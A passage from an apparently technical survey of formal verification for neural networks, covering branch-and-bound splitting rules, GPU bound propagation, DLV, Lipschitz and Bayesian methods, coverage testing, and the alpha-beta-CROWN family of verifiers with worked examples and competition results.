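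Most solvers finished a second set of 500 queries, about a small vehicle-collision network, in about ten seconds. Gurobi produced several false violations when given the problem without a special encoding.

### Choosing which ReLU to split

Splitting the inputs suits ACAS Xu, which has five, but even a small image has hundreds. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) repeated the comparison on two digit classifiers with 784 inputs, one with 1,226 ReLUs and one with 4,804. They first used queries that a MILP solver could answer in 100 seconds. In the same time, BaBSB solved far fewer of them, and Reluplex, Planet and reluBaB solved none. The repeated linear programs that had made reluBaB strong on ACAS Xu now took too long.

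Their new method, BaBSR, splits on ReLUs and ranks them with a score. Wong and Kolter's bound is a sum in which every undecided ReLU has its own terms, and the score estimates how much those terms would change if the ReLU's state were fixed. One backward pass gives the scores of all ReLUs. In the example, each ReLU scores 1, because each triangle adds 1 to the bound of 3. The estimate is optimistic, since splitting on ReLU *a* lowers the bound to 2 in the inactive case but leaves it at 3 in the active case.

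Given an hour per query, BaBSR solved more of the digit queries overall than the MILP solver or ETH Zurich's ERAN. On the smaller network, its lead shrank as the queries became harder, and the MILP solver did slightly better on the hardest. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's estimates become unreliable after many splits. On the larger network, each linear program took more than five seconds, so BaBSR probably never made enough splits for this to happen.

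The score also doesn't account for how ReLUs affect one another. If two neurons in a layer have nearly the same incoming weights, fixing one almost fixes the other, but the score includes only the effect of fixing the first. On small artificial networks built with such neurons, BaBSR was among the worst methods and the MILP solver was the best.

The ideal rule, known as strong branching, would try every possible split, compute the bounds that result, and keep the best. This takes too long with thousands of ReLUs. Jingyue Lu and Kumar trained a graph neural network in 2020 to imitate it, which worked well but required a lot of computation before the verifier could start. Filtered smart branching, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, needs no training. It works in two stages:

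1. Quick scores pick at most two candidates per layer. One of the scores favours ReLUs whose split should help in both cases.
2. For each candidate, the verifier computes real bounds for both cases with CROWN and with Wong and Kolter's method, and keeps the tighter. It splits on the candidate whose worse case has the best bound.

A network with six hidden layers therefore needs at most 24 bound calculations per choice, whatever its width. De Palma and colleagues found that the rule needed far fewer cases than the BaBSR score and performed about as well as the trained rule.

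Researchers still work on this choice. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* criticizes rules like BaBSR's for considering the whole region when the proof usually fails at a particular point. Suppose one neuron's input ranges from −2 to 18 and another's from −4 to 4, and the relaxation fails at a point where these inputs are 8 and 0. There the triangle overestimates the first ReLU by 1 and the second by 2, so splitting the second removes more error, even though the first's wider range makes it look more important.

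### Bounds on graphics processors

By 2019 solving linear programs was the main bottleneck. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) replaced the commercial solver with a method designed for neural networks. Its co-authors included Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind.

The method cuts the network into pieces and gives each piece its own copy of the values at the cut. A multiplier ρ then penalises disagreement between the copies. For the example, one piece contains the inputs and the first layer and produces a and b. The other contains the two triangles and the output, and has its own copies a′ and b′. With the same ρ for both neurons, the bound on y is the largest value of

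(a′/2 + 1) + (b′/2 + 1) − ρ(a′ + b′) + ρ(a + b).

The copies may take any values from −2 to 2, while a + b equals 2·x1. Since the pieces share no variables, the program can maximise each separately:

| ρ | Largest value of the ReLU piece | Largest value of the input piece | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

At ρ = 0.25 the ReLU piece is largest at a′ = 2, but the input piece is largest at x1 = 1, where a is 1 if x2 = 0. The copies differ by 1, so the program raises ρ. As with the earlier duals, the bound is valid whenever the program stops, whereas many linear programming methods give a usable bound only at the end.

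DeepMind's dual reaches the same optimum, but it also separates the value entering each ReLU from the value leaving it and links them with another multiplier. That multiplier should be 1 in the example. If it is still 0.5 when ρ has reached 0.5, the bound is 5 instead of 3. The Oxford version has no such multiplier, and Bunel and colleagues proved that its bound is never looser for the same ρ.

The calculations are the same as those for running a network forwards and backwards, so a graphics processor can bound hundreds of cases at once. Bunel and colleagues used this inside BaBSR on three colour-image classifiers, with an hour per query:

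| Bounds computed by | Timeouts, base network | Timeouts, wide network | Timeouts, deep network | Average time, deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, one processor core | 10.6% | 50.7% | 54.0% | 3,007 s |
| DeepMind's dual, GPU | 6.5% | 20.0% | 9.6% | 509 s |
| Lagrangian decomposition, GPU | 5.8% | 18.0% | 6.8% | 385 s |

Most of the gain came from moving to a graphics processor, since DeepMind's dual method, which also ran on one, achieved most of it too. The decomposition's bounds were looser than Gurobi's, so it had to check more cases. On the deep network, it checked 1,656 per query, compared with Gurobi's 300.

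De Palma and colleagues combined the decomposition with filtered smart branching in a framework called BaDNB, and report that it cut average verification times by factors of up to 50. BaDNB calculates the ranges of the hidden neurons once, before the first split, and never updates them, although updating them was the step that had helped most in 2017. They found that on large networks it is better to visit many cases with loose bounds than a few with tight ones.

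OVAL-BaB, the group's public tool, lets users choose among several bounding methods. One uses the tighter relaxation that treats a ReLU together with the weighted sum feeding it, which gives y ≤ 2 on the example. That relaxation can have exponentially many constraints, so the tool adds only those that currently matter. The OVAL team entered the competition in 2020 and 2021, but by then there was a faster way to compute bounds. *Beta-CROWN* (2021), whose method handles splits during bound propagation, reports that the decomposition was relatively slow and often timed out compared with other GPU verifiers.

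### DLV: exhaustive search through image changes

Model checking needs a finite list of states, such as those of a communication protocol. PRISM also calculates the probability of events, for instance that a message arrives within ten attempts. An image classifier has no such list of states, so the Oxford group had to create one.

In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues check a network's classification of an image using manipulations, which are small fixed steps that a user allows, such as making a pixel one unit brighter. Starting from the original image, their tool DLV applies one manipulation after another until it leaves the permitted region. Each sequence is called a "ladder", and all the ladders form a tree. If the network gives every image in the tree the same class, DLV reports that the classification is safe for these manipulations.

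DLV can also start in a hidden layer and then move deeper one layer at a time. In each layer it selects some neurons, sets ranges for them that cover the changes in the previous layer, and chooses steps fine enough to reproduce that layer's steps. The SMT solver Z3 solves the constraints. When DLV finds a change of class in a hidden layer, it works backwards to an image that would cause it.

One test shows why the deeper layers matter. A two-input network decided whether a point lay above or below a curve. Huang and colleagues chose the point (3.59, 1.11) and let each coordinate change by 1. Moving in steps of 1, the search at the input checked nine points, found the same class at all of them and reported the region safe, although the curve crossed it. When DLV moved to the first hidden layer, where it varied two neurons, its finer steps revealed the change of class.

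DLV ran on networks too large for Reluplex, including VGG16, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters. On one picture of a street sign, DLV changed 6,346 of the 3.2 million neurons in the second layer, and the network then classified the picture as a bird house. For another sign, DLV varied 20,000 neurons and found no change of class. When it could vary up to 450 neurons, DLV found misclassified versions of 98% of 500 handwritten digits. JSMA, an existing attack method, reached 99% with smaller changes.

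### What DLV's guarantee assumes

Huang and colleagues state that DLV finds a misclassification if one exists "for the given region and family of manipulations". Safety for the whole region follows only if every manipulation is minimal, meaning that no point between its start and its end has a class that differs from both. Any class that occurs along a minimal manipulation therefore also occurs at one of its ends. Huang and colleagues say that computing minimal manipulations is not practical, but for images they point to a natural smallest step, since a pixel has only 256 brightness levels.

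Even that finite search is far too large. If each of the 784 pixels of a digit may go up one level, go down one level or stay the same, there are 3^784 images, about 10^374. DLV therefore relies on shortcuts, and each weakens the guarantee:

- It varies only the neurons whose values are furthest from the layer's average. In the digit tests it took at most 450 of the 21,632 neurons in the first hidden layer.
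- It groups these neurons into features and assumes that the features are independent, so that it can change them one group at a time.
- It requires the steps in one layer to reproduce those in the layer before only approximately, because exact steps became too small to search.

A "safe" verdict from DLV is therefore much weaker than an UNSAT from Reluplex. The OVAL group left DLV out of its 2017 comparison because the tool lacked formal guarantees, and in 2019 Bunel and colleagues listed it with the unsound methods, which can establish only that a property is false. That classification fits DLV as Huang and colleagues ran it, but with minimal steps and a complete search, the theorem would make a "safe" verdict a proof.

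### Lipschitz constants and games

A Lipschitz constant meets the theorem's requirement by limiting how fast a function can change. If the constant is L, moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L·d. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that Kwiatkowska's group later used such constants to guarantee minimal manipulations. If the class scores are far enough apart at two neighbouring grid points, the class cannot change between them.

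The Stanford certificate already relied on a limit of this kind. For the example network, the constant is 2 when distance is measured as the largest change in any input. Since y is 0 at the centre, a single run there is enough to prove y ≤ 2.

The constant is hard to find. A simple method is to multiply together the largest row sum of absolute weights from each layer. That gives 2 × 2 = 4 here, so the single run proves only y ≤ 4, the same bound that intervals give. To prove y ≤ 2.5 with this constant, the verifier can cut the region into 16 squares with sides of 0.5. Every point in a square is within 0.25 of its centre, so y is at most 1 higher than at the centre. The largest value at any centre is 1.5, which gives a bound of exactly 2.5. Sixteen runs are enough for two inputs, but the same grid over 784 inputs would need 4^784 runs.

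DeepGO, which Wenjie Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska published in 2018, places its test points more cleverly. Take the example with x2 fixed at 0, so that y = 2·ReLU(x1), and use the constant 2:

1. At x1 = −1 the output is 0, and at x1 = 1 it is 2. Between them y can rise by at most 2 per unit from either end, and these two limits meet at x1 = 0.5, where y could be at most 3.
2. DeepGO runs the network at x1 = 0.5 and gets 1.
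3. The new limits peak at 2 on both sides of that point. The maximum is therefore 2, after three runs.

With several inputs, DeepGO runs a complete search over x2 for each trial value of x1, so the work multiplies with every input. Adding neurons only makes each run of the network slower, and the method works for sigmoid as well as ReLU. Ruan and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete in the number of inputs. DeepGO therefore suits large networks with few varying inputs, while branch-and-bound on ReLUs suits networks with many inputs and few undecided ReLUs. If the program estimates the Lipschitz constant from sampled slopes and the estimate is too low, the answer can be wrong.

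The group, which had already extended PRISM to games, also turned the search for adversarial images into a two-player game. Matthew Wicker, Min Wu and others developed it with Huang and Kwiatkowska from 2018. One player selects a feature of the image and the other chooses how to change pixels within it. If the players cooperate, the best result is the smallest change that alters the class. If the first player tries to prevent a change of class, the result measures how robust the features are. Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many partly random games and concentrates on promising moves, finds smaller and smaller changes that alter the class, and each one sets an upper limit on the smallest change needed. A second search method raises the lower limit. With a Lipschitz constant and a fine enough grid, the two limits enclose the true value up to a known error. On real images, the search usually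 runs out of time before the limits meet.

### Probabilities over the weights

In a Bayesian neural network, each weight has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value, which represents the uncertainty that remains after training. A property can hold for some values of the weights and fail for others, so the aim is to find the probability that it holds.

Suppose the example network multiplies both a and b by a weight w, which follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. For positive w the largest output is 2w, so y ≤ 2.5 holds whenever w is at most 1.25, which has a probability of about 99.4%. Larger networks have no such formula, so in 2019 Luca Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues estimated the probability by drawing networks at random and checking each one. By a standard inequality, 738 draws are enough to be within 0.05 of the true probability with 95%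 confidence.

A year later Wicker, Luca Laurenti, Andrea Patane and Kwiatkowska replaced the estimate with a proven lower limit, using bound propagation over ranges of both weights and inputs. If a verifier proves the property for every w from 0.8 to 1.2, the probability of safety is at least 95%, because w falls in that range 95% of the time. Proving the property for more ranges that don't overlap raises the lower limit. But bound propagation over both weights and inputs gives looser bounds than over inputs alone, and a network with thousands of weights needs very many ranges to cover most of the probability.

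### Liverpool: testing and reliability

At Liverpool, Huang moved further from proofs and toward testing. With Youcheng Sun, Daniel Kroening and others, he adapted coverage to neural networks. Coverage is a standard measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a program, and its simplest version for networks counts the neurons that at least one test activates. In the example, the input (1, 0) alone activates both ReLUs and so gives full coverage, but it tests only one of the four combinations of active and inactive ReLUs.

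The Liverpool criteria are stricter. They adapt a rule from aviation software that requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision by itself. For a network, a pair of tests must switch one neuron on or off without switching any others in its layer, and must change the sign of a neuron in the next layer. If the next layer of the example computes y − 0.5, the inputs (0, −0.2) and (0.5, 0.2) form such a pair. From the first input to the second, a changes from −0.2 to 0.7, b stays positive, and y rises from 0.2 to 1, which changes the sign of y − 0.5. The group's tool DeepConcolic generates missing tests by alternating between running the network and solving constraints for a new input.

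It is doubtful that higher coverage finds more faults, at least for neuron coverage, the simplest measure. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that increasing it led to fewer detected defects and made the inputs less natural.

Reliability assessment estimates how often a network will fail, which a single violation does not show. From 2021, Xingyu Zhao, Huang and colleagues divided the input space into small cells, estimated the failure rate in each, and weighted it by how often inputs from that cell occur in use. In the example, a verifier returns SAT for the query y ≤ 1.5 regardless of how the network is used. But the property fails for 14% of inputs if all are equally likely, and does not fail in use if x1 never exceeds 0.5. The result depends on how well the developers know which inputs will occur, and that distribution is hard to estimate for images.

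This approach suits large language models better than a verifier does, because nobody can write "gives no dangerous advice" as numeric input ranges and a condition on the outputs. In 2024 Yi Dong, Huang and colleagues argued for more systematic design and testing of guardrails, the programs that filter a language model's inputs and outputs. In 2025 Huang's group published FALCON, a method for removing chosen knowledge from a language model while keeping the rest. They tested it in experiments but gave no proof.

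### Why the competition tools use branch-and-bound

Reluplex, Planet and the MILP tools used branch-and-bound before the OVAL group pointed it out, so the scheme succeeded partly because it described what people were already doing. It also let groups put a better bound or splitting rule into an existing tool without changing the rest, which is how ETH Zurich's joint constraints and the Oxford splitting rule spread. *DEEPCDCL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which Huang co-authored, presents the DeepCDCL solver, which uses clause learning, and describes most leading verifiers as branch-and-bound tools.

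The competition also favours the scheme. It accepts only SAT and UNSAT as answers, so a probability or failure rate earns no points, and a tool that declared safety after a partial search would risk a 150-point penalty each time. Most of its image benchmarks have far too many inputs to cover with a grid, but branch-and-bound does not need to split ReLUs whose state the bounds have already fixed. Certified training makes such ReLUs more common.

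Kwiatkowska's and Huang's groups studied questions that a competition query can't express, such as how likely a network with uncertain weights is to be safe, or how often a system fails in use. PRISM had been built to calculate probabilities of this kind. These questions still make sense for networks that no complete verifier can handle, but the answers depend on assumptions about the weights or the inputs. A proof that covers every input in a region doesn't need those assumptions.

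## The alpha-beta-CROWN collaboration

Alpha-beta-CROWN, which has won every VNN-COMP since 2021, grew out of two lines of research. Huan Zhang, Tsui-Wei Weng, Cho-Jui Hsieh and others came from machine learning and wanted fast guarantees for image classifiers. Shiqi Wang and Suman Jana worked on computer security at Columbia University, where they built the verifiers ReluVal and Neurify. Wang, Zhang and Kaidi Xu brought the two lines together in 2021 as joint first authors of *Beta-CROWN*. The team has since added more methods, most of which tighten the same backward calculation of linear bounds.

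### Fast-Lin and CROWN

In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) studied how much an image must change before a network classifies it differently. They proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate this distance to within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons and distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes to all inputs. They therefore settled for a certified distance that may be shorter than the true one.

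Their method, Fast-Lin, encloses each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), the same parallelogram as in DeepZ, and substitutes back to the inputs. For the example network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), it gives

x1 ≤ y ≤ x1 + 2,

so y lies between −1 and 3. To find a certified distance, the program repeats the calculation for larger or smaller input regions until the proof only just succeeds. On networks small enough for Reluplex to find the exact distance, Weng and colleagues' certified distances were two to three times too short, but their program ran more than 10,000 times faster. On larger networks the distances were usually within about 10% of those from linear programming.

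Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, no longer required the lines to be parallel. Any line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1 stays below the ReLU. Their method, CROWN, chooses slope 1 or 0 by the same smaller-area rule as ETH Zurich's DeepPoly. The two groups independently developed nearly the same calculations.

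CROWN and DeepPoly break the tie in this example differently. With a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2, CROWN takes slope 1 and gets y ≥ a + b = 2·x1, so its lower bound is −2, worse than Fast-Lin's −1. DeepPoly takes slope 0 and gets 0, the true minimum.

CROWN's rule usually helped on trained networks. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN's certified distances were 26% longer than Fast-Lin's, and the calculation took less than twice as long. CROWN also covers smooth functions such as the sigmoid, bounding the curve with a tangent and the straight line joining its end points. The tangent is the upper bound where the curve bends downwards and the lower bound where it bends upwards. Handling smooth functions added only about 20% to the running time.

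### ReluVal and Neurify

The Columbia group's first verifier, ReluVal, also follows the inputs through the network as formulas. Liu and colleagues describe how it also repeatedly splits the input region. If a ReLU is undecided, ReluVal replaces its formula with plain numbers. In the example, ReLU(a) and ReLU(b) can then each take any value from 0 to 2, so ReluVal can only prove y ≤ 4, as with intervals. It then halves the range of one input and tries again, because in smaller boxes more ReLUs have a fixed state and keep their formulas. ReluVal can prove y ≤ 2.5 with seven boxes, while the triangle relaxation needs three. But each box takes little computation, and *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) reports that ReluVal was 200 times faster on average than the solver-based tools of the time.

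Cutting the input region stops working when a network has hundreds of inputs. Neurify, which the group presented in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), therefore uses sloped lines for undecided ReLUs and splits on neurons:

1. It computes linear bounds for the whole network and gives them to a linear programming solver.
2. If the solver finds no violation within the bounds, the property holds.
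3. If the solver finds one, Neurify runs that input through the real network to see whether the violation is genuine.
4. If it is false, Neurify picks neurons whose outputs the relaxation overestimates, refines their ranges, and calls the solver again.

Neurify thus already combined linear bounds with case splits on ReLUs. Its remaining bottleneck was the solver, which ran on ordinary processors.

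### auto_LiRPA and alpha-CROWN

The original CROWN formulas covered plain feedforward networks, so every new architecture needed its own derivation. In 2020 Xu, Zhouxing Shi, Zhang and others released auto_LiRPA, a library that automates the derivation. It treats a network as a computation graph, a diagram of operations that pass their results to later ones. Every operation has a rule for passing weights backwards. Where one value feeds several operations, the library adds up the weights passed back to it, as Wong and Kolter's backward pass did for x1 and x2.

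The same code therefore handles residual connections, recurrent networks and transformers. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, the team also lists pooling layers and trigonometric functions. The library runs on graphics processors through PyTorch, a common machine-learning package.

PyTorch also computes gradients, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues used these in alpha-CROWN, which they published in 2021. Instead of fixing the slope of each lower line by a rule, alpha-CROWN treats it as a number α that gradient steps can improve. With the same α for both ReLUs in the example,

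y ≥ α(a + b) = 2α·x1 ≥ −2α.

Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. Starting from CROWN's slope of 1, the steps move α towards 0 and raise the lower bound from −2 to 0. Slope 0 isn't always better, though. Slope 1 proves that y ≥ 2·x1, while slope 0 shows only that y − 2·x1 ≥ −2. A rule that chooses the slope from one neuron's range alone would choose the same slope in both cases.

Better slopes also narrow the ranges of the hidden neurons, and these ranges determine the triangles. A linear programming solver normally works with fixed triangles, so an optimised bound can be tighter than the solver's.

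### Beta-CROWN

When a verifier splits on ReLU(a), alpha-CROWN can replace the ReLU with 0 in one case and with a in the other. But it still maximizes over the whole input box, including the points where a has the wrong sign. Beta-CROWN uses multipliers to exclude those points, and MN-BaB later used multipliers for joint constraints.

Take the case a ≤ 0, and suppose that a later neuron needs an upper limit on x1 + x2. If the calculation ignores the split, the limit is 2. In this case, however, −(x1 + x2) is never negative, so adding any multiple β ≥ 0 of it can't make the quantity smaller:

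x1 + x2 ≤ (x1 + x2) − β(x1 + x2) = (1 − β)(x1 + x2).

| β | Upper limit on x1 + x2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 |

Gradient steps find the best value, β = 1. The multiplier adds one term to the backward pass, so the calculation runs on a graphics processor almost unchanged.

The multipliers can also show that a case is impossible. Suppose the allowed inputs have x1 between 0.5 and 1. Then a and b can't both be negative, since they add up to 2·x1. With a multiplier β on each split, the bound on y for the case where both are negative is −2β·x1, which is at most −β. This bound falls without limit as β grows, so the case contains no inputs. Without multipliers, a bound-propagation tool had to call a linear programming solver to find such cases.

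*Beta-CROWN* proves that the best α and β give the same bound as a linear program with the split constraints, if the ranges of the hidden neurons are fixed. Once the search has split every undecided ReLU, no relaxation remains and gradient steps converge to the exact answer, so the search is complete.

The main test used three CIFAR-10 classifiers with 100 queries each and a limit of one hour per query. These are some of the results for the smallest network, called "base", and for the "deep" one:

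| Method | Cases per query, base | Timeouts, base | Average time, base | Average time, deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with a linear programming solver | 1,021 | 36% | 2,368 s | 2,750 s |
| Search with alpha-CROWN, no multipliers | 119,523 | 17% | 695 s | 106 s |
| BaDNB (Oxford) | 38,239 | 7% | 309 s | 10.5 s |
| Beta-CROWN, BaBSR splitting rule | 509,609 | 6% | 226 s | 6.1 s |
| Beta-CROWN, filtered smart branching | 208,018 | 3% | 118 s | 5.7 s |

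On the base network, beta-CROWN examined about 1,760 cases per second, while the version with the solver needed more than two seconds per case. The times for the other tools came from their own developers, so hardware differences explain part of the gap. Oxford's splitting rule, filtered smart branching, nearly halved beta-CROWN's time on the base network, from 226 to 118 seconds. BaDNB uses the same rule, so it doesn't explain beta-CROWN's lead over BaDNB.

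Beta-CROWN also did well against methods that analyse a network more precisely in one pass. On the 510-neuron digit classifier where PRIMA had proved robustness for 510 of 1,000 images, beta-CROWN proved it for 699, taking 102 seconds per image. This result comes from both the multipliers and an MILP solver, which the team ran for 80% of the time budget on small networks like this one to compute some of the hidden neurons' ranges.

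A second comparison was with SDP-FO, a semidefinite verifier from 2020 whose authors included Dvijotham, Raghunathan and Liang. On an adversarially trained digit classifier, SDP-FO proved robustness for 43.4% of images and took more than 20 hours per image. Beta-CROWN proved it for 70.5% in 21 seconds each, and the highest possible figure was 76.5%. On six CIFAR-10 networks, beta-CROWN's figure was 2 to 14 percentage points higher than SDP-FO's. The semidefinite relaxation is tighter than the triangle relaxation on a single case, but beta-CROWN could split the query into thousands of cases in far less time.

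### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra inequality that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but some relaxed ones don't. One example is the joint constraint ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) ≤ 2, which ETH Zurich's methods derive. GCP-CROWN, from 2022, takes cuts from an MILP solver and gives each one a multiplier in the backward pass. On large image classifiers, the solver often runs out of time before producing any cuts. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced BICCOS, which takes cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself.

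Each ReLU has a variable z that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive, and in the relaxation z can take any value in between. For the property y ≤ 2.5, the upper bound on y is 2 when a is inactive, so a must be active in any violation. This gives the cut z_a = 1. The cut doesn't help the rest of the same search, because a is already active in all the remaining cases. BICCOS therefore starts by growing several small search trees that split on different neurons. A tree that splits on b first gives the cut z_b = 1. With both cuts, the only remaining case is the one where both ReLUs are active. In that case y equals 2·x1, which is at most 2, so the property is proved.

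Shorter cuts exclude more, as shorter clauses do in PICID. BICCOS scores each split by how much it improved the bound, drops the splits that helped least, and checks whether it can still prove the case. It repeats this until the proof fails. It also works through the search tree level by level, since cases near the top involve fewer splits. Unlike a learned clause, a cut can tighten bounds while several of its neurons are still undecided.

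Zhou and colleagues ran the three methods on the same hardware:

| Benchmark | Beta-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 26 | 29 |
| cifar100, 2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet, 2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

The solver's cuts provided most of the gain on the small networks of oval22 but none on the larger networks, where BICCOS proved five or six more queries than beta-CROWN. BICCOS made larger gains on some adversarially trained networks. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, it proved 54.5% of images robust, compared with 49% for GCP-CROWN. A later paper from the same group reports 51% for BICCOS on that network, so results for the same method can differ between papers by as much as the reported improvements.

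### Functions other than ReLU

The obvious place to split a ReLU is at zero. GenBaB, another part of the tool, can split a curved function at any chosen point and draw new bounding lines on each side. For example, when a lies between −2 and 2, the lowest line above a² is flat at 4, which is 4 too high at a = 0. After a split at 0, the upper line for the right half is 2a, which is never more than 1 above the curve.

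Transformers and models of power grids contain curved functions. No number of splits makes a curve exactly linear, and *Beta-CROWN* notes that completeness is difficult to guarantee for these functions. On a 2024 benchmark of vision transformers, beta-CROWN proved 59% of the queries.

### Clip-and-Verify

In principle, beta-CROWN can tighten the ranges of all hidden neurons in every case. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Clip-and-Verify* that this takes too long in practice because a network has far more hidden neurons than outputs. Like BaDNB, existing implementations computed the ranges once and kept them, which leaves the bounds in each case looser.

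Their first method, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box with bounds that the verifier has already computed. In the example, the first pass gives y ≤ x1 + 2. Every input with x1 ≤ 0.5 therefore satisfies y ≤ 2.5, and the verifier needs to keep only the inputs with x1 between 0.5 and 1. In this smaller box, a and b both lie between −0.5 and 2. The new upper lines are 0.8(a + 0.5) and 0.8(b + 0.5), which add up to

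0.8(2·x1 + 1) ≤ 2.4.

This proves the property without any case splits. In one network with three hidden layers, updating the ranges this way took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for a full recalculation.

Relaxed clipping can't use every constraint. The split a ≤ 0, for instance, leaves the box unchanged, because each input can still reach both of its limits. Complete clipping applies the constraint to each neuron directly. For a neuron that computes 2·x1 + x2, the box alone gives an upper limit of 3. With a multiplier β on the split, the limit becomes

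|2 − β| + |1 − β|.

This changes slope only where one of the weights reaches zero, at β = 1 and β = 2, so the program needs to compare only a few points. Here the limit is 1. With several constraints, the program adjusts one multiplier at a time. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round even when the team stopped it after ten steps, while the method on the graphics processor took 0.0028 seconds.

Clipping reduced the number of cases on every benchmark, but not always the time:

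| Benchmark | Cases, no clipping | Cases, complete clipping | Time, no clipping | Time, relaxed clipping | Time, complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (controller stability) | 142 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 98 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 150 s | 169 s |
| nn4sys (parts of computer systems) | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

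Complete clipping reduced the number of cases in the stability benchmark by 96% but the time by only 27%, and it nearly doubled the time on nn4sys. The number of solved queries rose from 138 to 139 on ACAS Xu and stayed the same on the other two benchmarks.

Complete clipping made more difference on hard problems. Two of these problems were to prove that a neural controller brings a simulated quadrotor drone back to its target from a large range of states. Without clipping, alpha-beta-CROWN solved neither within three days. Complete clipping solved the first in 22 hours, after 1.1 billion cases, and the second, which had a larger range of states, in 29 hours. Relaxed clipping solved only the first, in 58 hours.

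Clipping also helped with image classifiers. On the 2024 cifar100 benchmark, BICCOS proved 131 queries with clipping and 121 without it.

### Why the tool keeps winning

The quadrotor proof could process about 14,000 cases per second because the verifier bounds cases in batches on a graphics processor. Verifiers that spent more computation on each case, such as PRIMA and SDP-FO, fell behind. The newer layers of the method add precision, and BICCOS and Clip-and-Verify succeeded on large networks partly because they don't need an outside solver for each step.

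Published methods are not enough to win, though. In 2026 Max Peeperkorn and Elena Botoeva of the University of Kent entered Bright, which uses the same optimised bounds and multipliers as alpha-beta-CROWN, and it came seventh. Bright is still under development and reads only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, so it entered 11 benchmarks while alpha-beta-CROWN entered all 30. The scoring rules heavily favour tools that enter more benchmarks.

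Kaulen and colleagues list eight members of the team behind the entry in 2025, and Ladner and colleagues list nine in 2026, all at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Zhang is the faculty adviser and Xiangru Zhong the student lead. Only they and Duo Zhou were on both teams, so continuity between the two years comes mostly from the code and Zhang's supervision.

The team also tunes the tool, publishing a separate version for each year's competition and advising people to use the main version for anything else. The NeuralSAT team, by contrast, says its tool, which came fourth in 2026, needs no tuning. Nobody has measured how much of alpha-beta-CROWN's lead comes from its settings.

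### What the tool leaves out

Alpha-beta-CROWN computes with ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers and, unlike DeepZ, does not round its bounds outwards. It may therefore accept a false proof if a bound clears the threshold by less than the accumulated rounding error. The competition's SoundnessBench can catch some wrong answers, but only on the networks it contains.

Unlike Marabou and PICID, the tool also doesn't produce a proof for an UNSAT answer that a separate program could check. In principle, the multipliers could serve as a certificate, because any valid α and β give a true bound and a checker would only have to repeat one backward pass for each case. A proof with a billion cases would still be enormous, and the checker would need exact arithmetic to rule out rounding errors.

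Some benchmarks also require a Gurobi licence. For small networks, alpha-beta-CROWN can pass the whole query to an MILP solver, using ranges from alpha-CROWN to make the problem easier. GCP-CROWN also gets its cuts from an MILP solver.

### Other tools built on the library

Since auto_LiRPA is separate from the search, other groups can use it in their own verifiers. NeuralSAT uses it to compute bounds. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used it to build SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool for the 2026 competition. SuperSimple first runs an attack. If the attack fails, it tries CROWN and then alpha-CROWN. If neither proves the property, it returns "unknown" rather than splitting the query into cases.

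SuperSimple solved 1,551 queries in 2026, and alpha-beta-CROWN solved 3,164. A user with no special knowledge can therefore solve about half as many queries as the winner with an attack and two bounding methods. The comparison slightly understates these methods, because SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics processor. Kaulen also intended the tool as a check on the benchmarks. If it solves nearly all the queries in a benchmark, that benchmark is no longer very useful for comparing advanced verifiers.

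## Imperial College London: Venus and VeriNet

Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London worked for nearly two decades on multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots act in a shared environment, before he turned to neural networks. According to his page, he received a doctorate in 1999 in epistemic logic, a logic for statements about what an agent knows, and then moved to model checking. With Hongyang Qu and Franco Raimondi he built MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems. It can decide, for example, whether an agent always knows that its message has arrived, or whether a group of agents has a strategy that guarantees a given outcome.

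MCMAS needs a description of every agent as a set of states and rules. In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) expected machine learning to supply much of the behaviour of robots and other autonomous systems, but knew of only a few attempts to verify the resulting networks.

### Writing a network as an integer program

Their answer was to describe each ReLU by four linear constraints and one variable that must be 0 or 1. For c = ReLU(a), with a between −2 and 2, the constraints are

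c ≥ 0, c ≥ a, c ≤ a + 2(1 − d), c ≤ 2d.

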